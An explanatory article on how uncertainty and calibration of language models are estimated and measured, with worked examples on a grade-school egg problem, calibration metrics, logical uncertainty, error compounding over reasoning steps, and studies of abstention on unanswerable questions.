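# Uncertainty estimation and calibration for language models on multi-step mathematical reasoning

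## Confidence, calibration and step-by-step solutions

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw from those probabilities usually determines the next token. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce one right answer and one wrong one. Uncertainty estimation is the study of how to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, so that a user can decide which answers to check, or a developer can set a level of risk above which the system gives no answer.

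Researchers developed many of the methods on factual question answering. In mathematics, a model usually writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. A confidence score can therefore apply to the problem, the final answer or a single step.

Researchers do not agree on whether uncertainty and confidence are distinct. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines uncertainty as the spread in what the model might output, which has no true value to compare it with, while confidence concerns whether a given prediction is correct, which can be checked by marking the answer. The distinction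 is useful because a model can produce the same wrong answer on every run, with no spread in its answers.

### What "how sure is the model?" can mean

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate their method with a word problem like this one. A farmer collects 16 eggs a day, eats three for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? The solution takes three steps: 16 − 3 = 13 eggs remain after breakfast, 13 − 4 = 9 remain after baking, and she earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

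*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes an open-ended factual question about the function of the STARD10 protein. The reference answer is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein. Meta's Llama 2 gave fluent replies about cell adhesion in one run, meiotic recombination in another and lipid breakdown in the liver in a third.

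For either question, one thing a person might want to know is the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this the model's expected accuracy and define it for a question $x$ as

$$\mu(x) = \Pr[\hat{y} \text{ is correct}], \quad \hat{y} \text{ sampled from the model's answers to } x.$$

If 70% of attempts at the egg problem end in 18, then $\mu = 0.7$. Estimating $\mu$ doesn't require seeing a particular answer, so a system can do it before generating anything.

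Someone who has a finished solution wants to know the probability that its answer is right. If the solution skips the baking and ends in 13 × 2 = 26, the model's chance of solving the problem is still 0.7, but a careful reader would give this answer a probability near zero. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called the model's estimate of its chance of solving the problem P(IK), for "I know", and its estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right P(True).

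Confidence can be estimated for each step of a solution as well as for the final answer. In the solution that ends in 26, the line 16 − 3 = 13 is correct and the error comes after it. The probability that a step is correct can differ considerably from its success probability, which is the chance that a given model, continuing from that step, reaches the right answer. After the correct line 16 − 3 = 13, the success probability might be only 0.8, because some continuations omit the baking. After a wrong line, 16 − 3 = 12, it might be 0.1, because a few continuations correct the error.

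The STARD10 answer has no steps in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues also split longer texts, such as biographies, into factual claims and score each one. But unlike a wrong egg count, which carries through to the earnings, a wrong birthplace need not make the next claim about a career wrong.

More knowledge would remove the doubt about both the eggs and the protein. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, and they call uncertainty that comes from chance in the world itself aleatoric. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of training data would settle it. Their epistemic example is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5 but which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave as 6.

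### Four families of estimate

**Sampled answers.** The most direct method is to run the model several times and compare the results. Wang and colleagues sample $m$ solutions, set the working aside and take a majority vote over the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" introduced this vote, which it called self-consistency, to choose better answers. The winning answer's share of the votes also serves as a confidence score, and "self-consistency" below means that share. Suppose ten solutions to the egg problem give 18 seven times, 26 twice and 14 once (the 14 comes from pricing the seven eggs she used instead of the nine she sold). The self-consistency is then 7/10 = 0.7.

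Semantic entropy takes in the whole answer distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the different final answers the model might produce. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. In the discrete version of the method, $p_c$ is simply the share of samples in the group. For the egg problem this gives

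$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give ln 10, about 2.30. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same self-consistency of 0.7 but an entropy of 0.94, because the minority answers scatter more.

Answers that mean the same thing must be grouped together before the entropy is calculated. If four of the seven correct solutions write "18" and three write "18 dollars", comparing the raw text gives counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.28 even though the seven answers are equivalent. A short clean-up routine fixes this for numbers. For sentences, Farquhar and colleagues use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other. Even so, their procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups for a question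 about when a television service launched, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model is correct. As Yang and colleagues note, the measured share of correct answers has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/k$, where $\mu$ is the expected accuracy and $k$ is the number of samples. At $\mu = 0.7$, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred, the number they use to measure expected accuracy. More samples do not help when most of them agree on a wrong answer. If 26 had received seven of the ten votes and the correct answer, 18, had received two, the self-consistency would still be 0.7 and the entropy 0.80. Liang and colleagues give an example in which samples from a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, agree on a wrong answer to a mathematics question.

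**Stated confidence.** Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute. Verbalized confidence is a probability of being right that the model writes in its output, such as "90%". The prompt may include a proposed answer or only the question, and *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) implements both forms. A variant asks for a verbalized probability distribution, which is a list of possible answers with probabilities that sum to one, for example 18 with 0.80, 26 with 0.15 and 14 with 0.05.

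P(True) is closely related to these methods. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to predict whether the model will be right.

**Token probabilities.** Where the software exposes them, the probabilities behind each token come at almost no extra cost. The probability of a whole output $y$ of length $L$ is the product

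$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

and one minus this product is the simplest uncertainty score in the comparison by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Long solutions distort it. If every token has probability 0.98, a 60-token solution has probability 0.30 and a wordier 200-token version of the same reasoning has 0.02. Length normalization replaces the product by the geometric mean, which is 0.98 in both cases. Other scores use the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over positions or taken at its highest point. All of them mix doubt about the mathematics with doubt about phrasing, since a toss-up between "so" and "therefore" lowers the product just as a toss-up between 9 and 13 does.

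**Step scorers.** The last family uses a model trained to judge solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to judge whether complete solutions were correct, generated many candidates for each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. A process reward model scores each step. Depending on its training labels, the score estimates either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. Step scores are commonly combined into one score for the solution by multiplying them or taking the lowest: scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90 give 0.51 by the product and 0.60 by the minimum. Confidence in the intermediate steps can also be used to weight each sampled solution's vote, as in earlier work described in *Learning When to Sample* (2026).

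### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, an idea that Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, trace to forecasting. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $z_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

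$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale.

Ten answers are enough to compute the usual measures by hand. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.5, and two of those are right. Overall accuracy is 0.6.

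Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.10. The result depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses twenty bins of equal width, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces bins with a smoothed estimate. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

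The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The ten answers score 0.21, and lower is better. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, a stated confidence of $c$ has an expected score of

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $c = q$. Honest reporting is thus the best policy under this score, a property that makes it useful as a training reward. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ also explains why the chance of solving a question and the chance that one answer is right need separate scoring. For the egg problem with $\mu = 0.7$, a confidence of 0.7 on every attempt matches the chance of solving exactly, yet it scores 0.21 on average against the individual outcomes. Yang and colleagues prove that the two ways of scoring always differ by this variance. An estimator that reads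 the finished solution can get below 0.21, because it can tell an answer of 18 from one of 26.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

Six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two, and the other ten are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

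The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures what a user gains by throwing answers away. Discard the least certain answers first and plot the average quality of those that remain; a good score makes the curve climb quickly. Vashurin and colleagues compare the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

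If ties are ordered randomly, the three areas are about 0.74, 0.60 and 0.91, which gives a PRR of 0.45. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations.

The table shows what happens to the same ten answers when only the confidence attached to them changes.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
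| 0.8 and 0.4 (each group's true accuracy) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.009 and 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The third row shows a well-known weakness of ECE. A system that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But its scores don't help in deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers all get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. The last row has the opposite problem, since its scores are still useful for ranking answers but worthless as probabilities.

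Both faults worsen the Brier score, and splitting the score shows which is present. For the first row, 0.21 = 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.01. The 0.24 is the score of the constant forecast. The 0.04, called resolution, is the gain from separating a group with 80% accuracy from one with 40%. The 0.01 is the penalty for being 0.1 too high in each group. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of split on real data and found that agreement between samples had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence, although both had an ECE of about 0.04.

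### The test sets and the errors they leave

Most of the mathematical experiments draw on four sources. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that the standard solutions take two to eight calculations. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty; many papers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder contest with two versions a year, each containing fifteen problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that MATH includes some older AIME problems. *OlympiadBench* (2024) contains 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and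 physics, in English and Chinese, and 57% of them include images.

Two sets of factual questions are used for comparison. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles that each require facts from more than one document.

Mathematical answers are easier to mark than factual answers in free text. A MATH answer is unique once a program has standardized its notation, so the program can compare it with the key character by character. Marking a free-text answer requires judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing, and Liang and colleagues point out that papers compare their results despite using different rules for this judgement. Marking errors look the same as confidence errors, because a method that gives a correct answer 95%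 confidence is penalized if that answer is marked wrong.

Confidence metrics are harder to interpret when a model makes very few errors. If a model solves 490 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, assigning 100% confidence to every answer gives an ECE and a Brier score of 0.02. Both look excellent only because errors are rare. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this effect on ECE. AUROC does reveal that the constant score is uninformative, but it depends on only ten wrong answers, each of which accounts for a tenth of the result. Moving a single error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers a perfect AUROC from 1 to 0.9. A model that misses two of the thirty problems on one year's AIME leaves even fewer errors to study.

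Researchers respond by making the test harder or by changing the mix of answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that came with some of their questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. *Probability is Not Enough* draws equal numbers of right and wrong answers before it computes its measures. Balancing gives the errors more weight but changes what the figures mean. A constant confidence of 100% has an ECE of 0.02 when a model makes ten errors on MATH-500, but an ECE of 0.50 when those ten errors are balanced with ten correct answers.

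## What changes when each step has one correct outcome

The numbers in a well-posed calculation determine its answer, so the ideal forecast for any proposed answer is either 0 or 100%. In the egg problem, a reasoner who made no mistakes would put all the probability on 18, so every vote for 26 or 14 reflects a limit of the model rather than the question. Other questions leave doubt that no reasoner could remove. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains simulated cases of this kind, such as a memo that describes a research paper and asks whether reviewers will accept it, but leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome. Dai and colleagues set the rules that produce the cases, so they can calculate the exact chance of acceptance. For one memo it is 0.860, which makes 86% the ideal forecast.

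Having one correct outcome per step should help methods that estimate risk from the spread of a model's answers. Spread can mean that the model does not know the answer or that the question has several good answers, but a well-posed calculation has only one.

### Uncertainty about claims that are already settled

Doubt about the egg problem and doubt about the STARD10 protein are both epistemic, but a solver would resolve them differently. Learning what the protein does requires information that isn't in the question. The egg problem supplies everything except the arithmetic, so doubt about its answer is logical uncertainty, or doubt about a claim that already follows from what one knows.

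*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference using a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. Someone can work out the output by thinking if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but not if the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for doubt about the result of a calculation. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any true statement then implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a person who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit before computing it. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, discusses someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute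 the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the rule with a market. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities while a slower process proves theorems. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. They require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" were 30 cents at every large *n*. Only about a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a trader who kept selling would gain 20 cents a share on average. The price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on this market and points out that paying traders only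 when a proof appears would put a price on provability instead of truth. The original construction avoids this, and the prices of a sentence and its negation still add up to one.

A probability of 10% can therefore be reasonable for a claim that is already definitely true or false. Likewise, 70% confidence in an answer to the egg problem can be reasonable, because it describes how often a reasoner in this position is right. The theory also requires some consistency before the calculation is finished. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive results should not add up to more than one. However, the theory provides a standard, not a working method. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

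### Why spread points to error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out what a single correct answer implies for uncertainty scores. Let $p$ be the model's answer distribution and $p^*$ the true one, both over answers grouped by meaning. The model's total uncertainty, measured against the truth, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

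$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution and depends only on the question. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If the question has one correct answer $y^*$, then $H(p^*) = 0$ and the whole expression becomes $-\ln p(y^*)$. In the egg problem, the model gives 18 a probability of 0.7, so its epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats.

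Nobody can compute the epistemic uncertainty without knowing the right answer, but the entropy of the model's own answers gives a lower bound. The ten egg solutions had an entropy of 0.80 nats over three answers. At that entropy, no answer, including the correct one, can have a probability above about 0.71, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.71, or 0.34 nats. High entropy always means that the model has given the right answer too little probability.

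Low entropy carries a weaker guarantee, because a model can settle on a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues use the model's average error to bound how often this can happen. For example, suppose $-\ln p(y^*)$ averages 0.3 nats over a set of questions, and the entropy is below 0.2 nats for 80% of them. An entropy that low means the model gives one answer a probability of at least about 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right answer $y^*$ has a probability of at most about 0.05, so $-\ln p(y^*)$ is at least about 3.0 nats. Such cases can make up at most 0.3/3.0 = 10% of all questions, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.3. That is at most one in eight of the low-entropy questions, and in the rest the model gives the right answer a probability of at least about 0.95.

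The guarantee depends on the model's average error being low. If the average error in the same example were 2.4 nats, the bound would allow every low-entropy answer to be wrong. The theory therefore gives no assurance that agreement indicates correctness on problems that a model mostly fails. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* extends this criticism to the whole field, arguing that most methods measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another and so miss stable wrong answers.

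When a question has several correct answers, high entropy is not a reliable sign of epistemic uncertainty either. One question in the datasets that Tomov and colleagues assembled asks for one essential component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, with estimated true probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that matches these probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty. If it spread the same probabilities over 18, 26 and 14 in the egg problem, its epistemic uncertainty would be at least 1.02 nats. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution a model gives over $K$ answers, one possible true distribution makes its epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least $\ln K$, so no formula that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Knowing that the question is a well-posed calculation provides the missing information, which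 is that only one answer is correct.

The argument applies to an ideal reasoner's probabilities. A real model may still assign probability to several wrong results, so it may be able to list alternatives when asked, even though only one answer is correct.

### The result of a step and the choice of the next

Subtracting 3 from 16 has one correct result, but a solver often has several good choices for the next step. In the egg problem, one solver may start with 16 − 3 = 13, while another may first add the eggs the farmer uses, 3 + 4 = 7, and then calculate 16 − 7. Similarly, a solver can factor a quadratic equation or apply the quadratic formula. A step can also be correct but useless, such as converting the eggs to dozens.

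A model can be uncertain about which step to take even when a problem has only one correct answer, because different steps can lead to that answer. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and a model starts with a subtraction 60% of the time and an addition 40% of the time, reaching 18 in 95% of cases either way. The entropy of its first line is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. If all the incorrect solutions end in 26, the entropy of the final answers is only 0.20 nats. An uncertainty score computed from the first line would be high even though the choice of first step doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

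The choice is not always harmless. For routes $r$ and final answers $a$,

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r).$$

If the subtraction route succeeds 99% of the time and the addition route only 80% of the time, the model's overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.91, and knowing which route it took helps a lot in estimating the risk of error. But the entropy of the first line is still 0.67 nats, regardless of how well either route works.

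Comparing final answers avoids most of this difficulty, because correct solutions reach the same number even when their steps differ. Proofs can't be compared this way, because they have no final number and two correct proofs of the same statement may share almost no lines.

### How errors add up over many steps

A long calculation gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a solution has $N$ steps, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$ whatever happened in the others, and the final answer is right only if every step is right. Then, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out,

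$$P(\text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

If each step is 99% accurate, the chance of a right answer is about 0.82 over 20 steps and 0.37 over 100. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular form of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and to a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. In that form, every token counts as a step, and the conclusion is that long outputs are bound to fail.

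The same formula also shows that a small gain in step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves it for the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. With step accuracy $p$, this length is $\ln s / \ln p$. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

Small errors in confidence grow in the same way. If a model's steps are right 98% of the time but a step scorer gives each of them 0.99, the product of the scores over 20 steps is 0.82, while the true figure is 0.67. Over 100 steps, the product is 0.37 and the true figure is 0.13.

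Real solutions violate the formula's assumptions in ways that can make its estimate too low or too high. One is that errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined tasks in which a model has to keep track of a changing state, and found an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after a wrong one. If these two rates held throughout, the average would be 0.033. Treating the steps as independent at that average gives a 51% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the true chance would be slightly higher, at 53%, because some of the errors fall in solutions that have already failed. The same study found that errors become more frequent deeper into a solution, which makes long derivations less likely to be correct.

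Corrections matter more when each step has one correct outcome. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorted errors in a chain of thought by what happened afterwards. Of the early errors, 33.5% carried through, the model corrected 29.3%, and later reasoning bypassed 37.2%. Of the late errors, 22.5% carried through. The task made a larger difference than the position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, 4.8% carried through on GSM8K and 38.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

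*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still reach the right answer when a solution contains at least one detected failure. On MATH-500, reasoning models did so in 40.8% of cases, two to three times the rate of instruction-following models not trained to reason at length. With 20 steps at 99% accuracy each, the chance of a right answer is 0.82 if no failed solutions recover and 0.89 if 40.8% of them do.

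Errors can also cancel. A solver who writes 16 − 3 = 12 and then 12 − 4 = 9 has made two mistakes and still reaches the correct answer, 18. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the steps are correct than the formula implies.

Arbuzov and colleagues object to the formula on other grounds. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, the "key" ones, depend on distant context and carry most of the risk, and they replace the single error rate with two:

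$$P(\text{right}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key. The uneven rates alone change very little. With 9 key tokens that fail 5% of the time and 91 others that fail 0.01% of the time, this formula gives 0.62, and a uniform rate with the same average gives 0.63. What slows the decay is the further assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis drawn from other people's work and do not measure it. It is plausible for an essay, where much of the text follows from a few decisions. A derivation in which every line requires a new calculation seems less likely to behave that way.

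Sampling several solutions helps less when they tend to fail together. Suppose each of three solutions is right with probability 0.7. If their errors are independent, at least two are right 78% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, at least two are right only 70% of the time, and unanimous agreement doesn't make the answer any more likely to be correct. A model that misreads "bakes with four" will probably misread it on many runs. Arbuzov and colleagues expect missing knowledge to produce the same error in every sample and reasoning slips to vary, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

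### The same questions with one answer and with several

The theory predicts that uncertainty scores work better when only one answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) tests this by changing the number of acceptable answers while keeping the subject fixed. Comparing a mathematics test with a trivia test would be a poor check, because the two also differ in subject, difficulty and answer length.

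Goloburda and colleagues started from factual questions with several correct answers and produced three versions of each. In the first, any of the correct answers was acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the second, OpenAI's GPT-5 added details until only one answer was correct. The third was the single-answer question with details removed until nobody could tell what it was about, so the right response was to ask for clarification. Human annotators checked, corrected or rejected every question, which left 539 complete triplets. The researchers then ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models: two Llama models, one Gemma, one Qwen and GPT-4.1.

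The table gives the average PRR over the five models for some of the methods. The semantic density score combines agreement between samples with their probabilities. The last column mixes single-answer questions with unclear ones, so a good score there has to flag both wrong answers and questions that needed clarification.

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
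|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

All 16 methods did best, on average, on questions with one correct answer. The models were about equally accurate on the single-answer and multi-answer versions, so difficulty does not explain why the methods did worse on the multi-answer ones. If a question asks for a desert animal and a model spreads its probability evenly over four correct answers, sequence probability gives each a probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty score of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, as if the model were unsure. Samples also disagree because the model has several correct answers to choose from.

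Verbalized confidence fell furthest, from an average of 0.611 to 0.262, although it doesn't depend directly on spread. Scores varied widely between models. On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1 reached 0.855, about twice the score of the smaller Llama and of Gemma. With several correct answers, its stated confidence remained competitive with the other methods, while that of the larger Llama dropped sharply. Contrary to the general pattern, 7 of the 16 methods scored slightly higher with several correct answers on the Qwen model, and 4 did so on the smaller Llama.

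Tomov and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's true epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treat as having one answer per question. It scored 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on their two sets of questions with several answers. At the highest levels of ambiguity, many methods ranked the questions in the wrong order more often than not.

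These figures need some care because Tomov and colleagues define the true distribution by how often each answer occurs with the subject of the question in Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that always replies "Elsa" therefore counts as badly mistaken even though its answer is valid. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer, so their smaller drop better indicates what a user would lose when deciding which answers to check.

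Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, report that TriviaQA also contains ambiguous questions. They used a language model to label the questions, and it marked about 16% as underspecified. They too found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions, and that giving an error predictor information about which questions are ambiguous raised the PRR of individual scores by over 10 points in some cases. They also cite a partly contrary result from the 2025 paper that introduced the MAQA dataset, which found that verbalized confidence became less reliable on questions with several correct answers, while entropy and agreement between samples stayed fairly reliable. In the table above, verbalized confidence also drops more than semantic entropy (0.35 against 0.16), though semantic entropy clearly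 gets worse too.

These experiments test recall of facts, with answers a few words long, so they are not evidence about derivations. They support one part of the argument, that a single correct answer makes a given score more useful. They don't show whether this advantage holds in a long solution with many valid routes and many chances of error. The theory suggests that it should hold best for scores that compare final answers and worst for scores computed from every token of the working.

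### Mathematical problems with missing information

The argument so far depends on the problem being well posed. Suppose the farmer collects 16 eggs, eats *some* for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. If she eats $b$ eggs, she earns 24 − 2$b$ dollars, so no single number is correct. A model might assume a different value of $b$ on each run, and the spread in its answers would be a useful warning. It might also ignore breakfast and answer 24 on every run. Goloburda and colleagues mostly saw the second pattern with their unclear factual questions. The models almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

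In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models detect such gaps. They deleted everything before the final question in GSM8K problems, which would reduce the egg problem to "How much does she earn a day?" They did the same to questions from the MMLU exam collection and added an existing set of unanswerable word problems. A model passed if it declined to give a definite answer, for instance by pointing out what was missing.

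Training to reason made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average across the benchmark, and they also did worse on the mathematics and science sets, the subjects they had trained on. Letting s1.1 think longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate did not improve on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on the unanswerable word problems.

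Across the openly released Tülu 3 checkpoints, abstention fell after the stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such a clear-cut reward pushes models towards definite answers. This hypothesis is reasonable because, if every training problem has an answer, a model never gains anything by noticing that a problem has none.

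The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models a few months later, and found that they detect internally when a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. The evidence for newer models comes from factual questions. Goloburda and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using methods that need only the models' text, and the uncertainty scores again became less useful when questions had several answers or lacked information.

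A model's written reasoning may indicate its uncertainty better than its final answer does. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in reasoning models' chains of thought than in their answers, but counting that doubt as abstention also produced more false positives on answerable questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

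## Calibration with and without written reasoning

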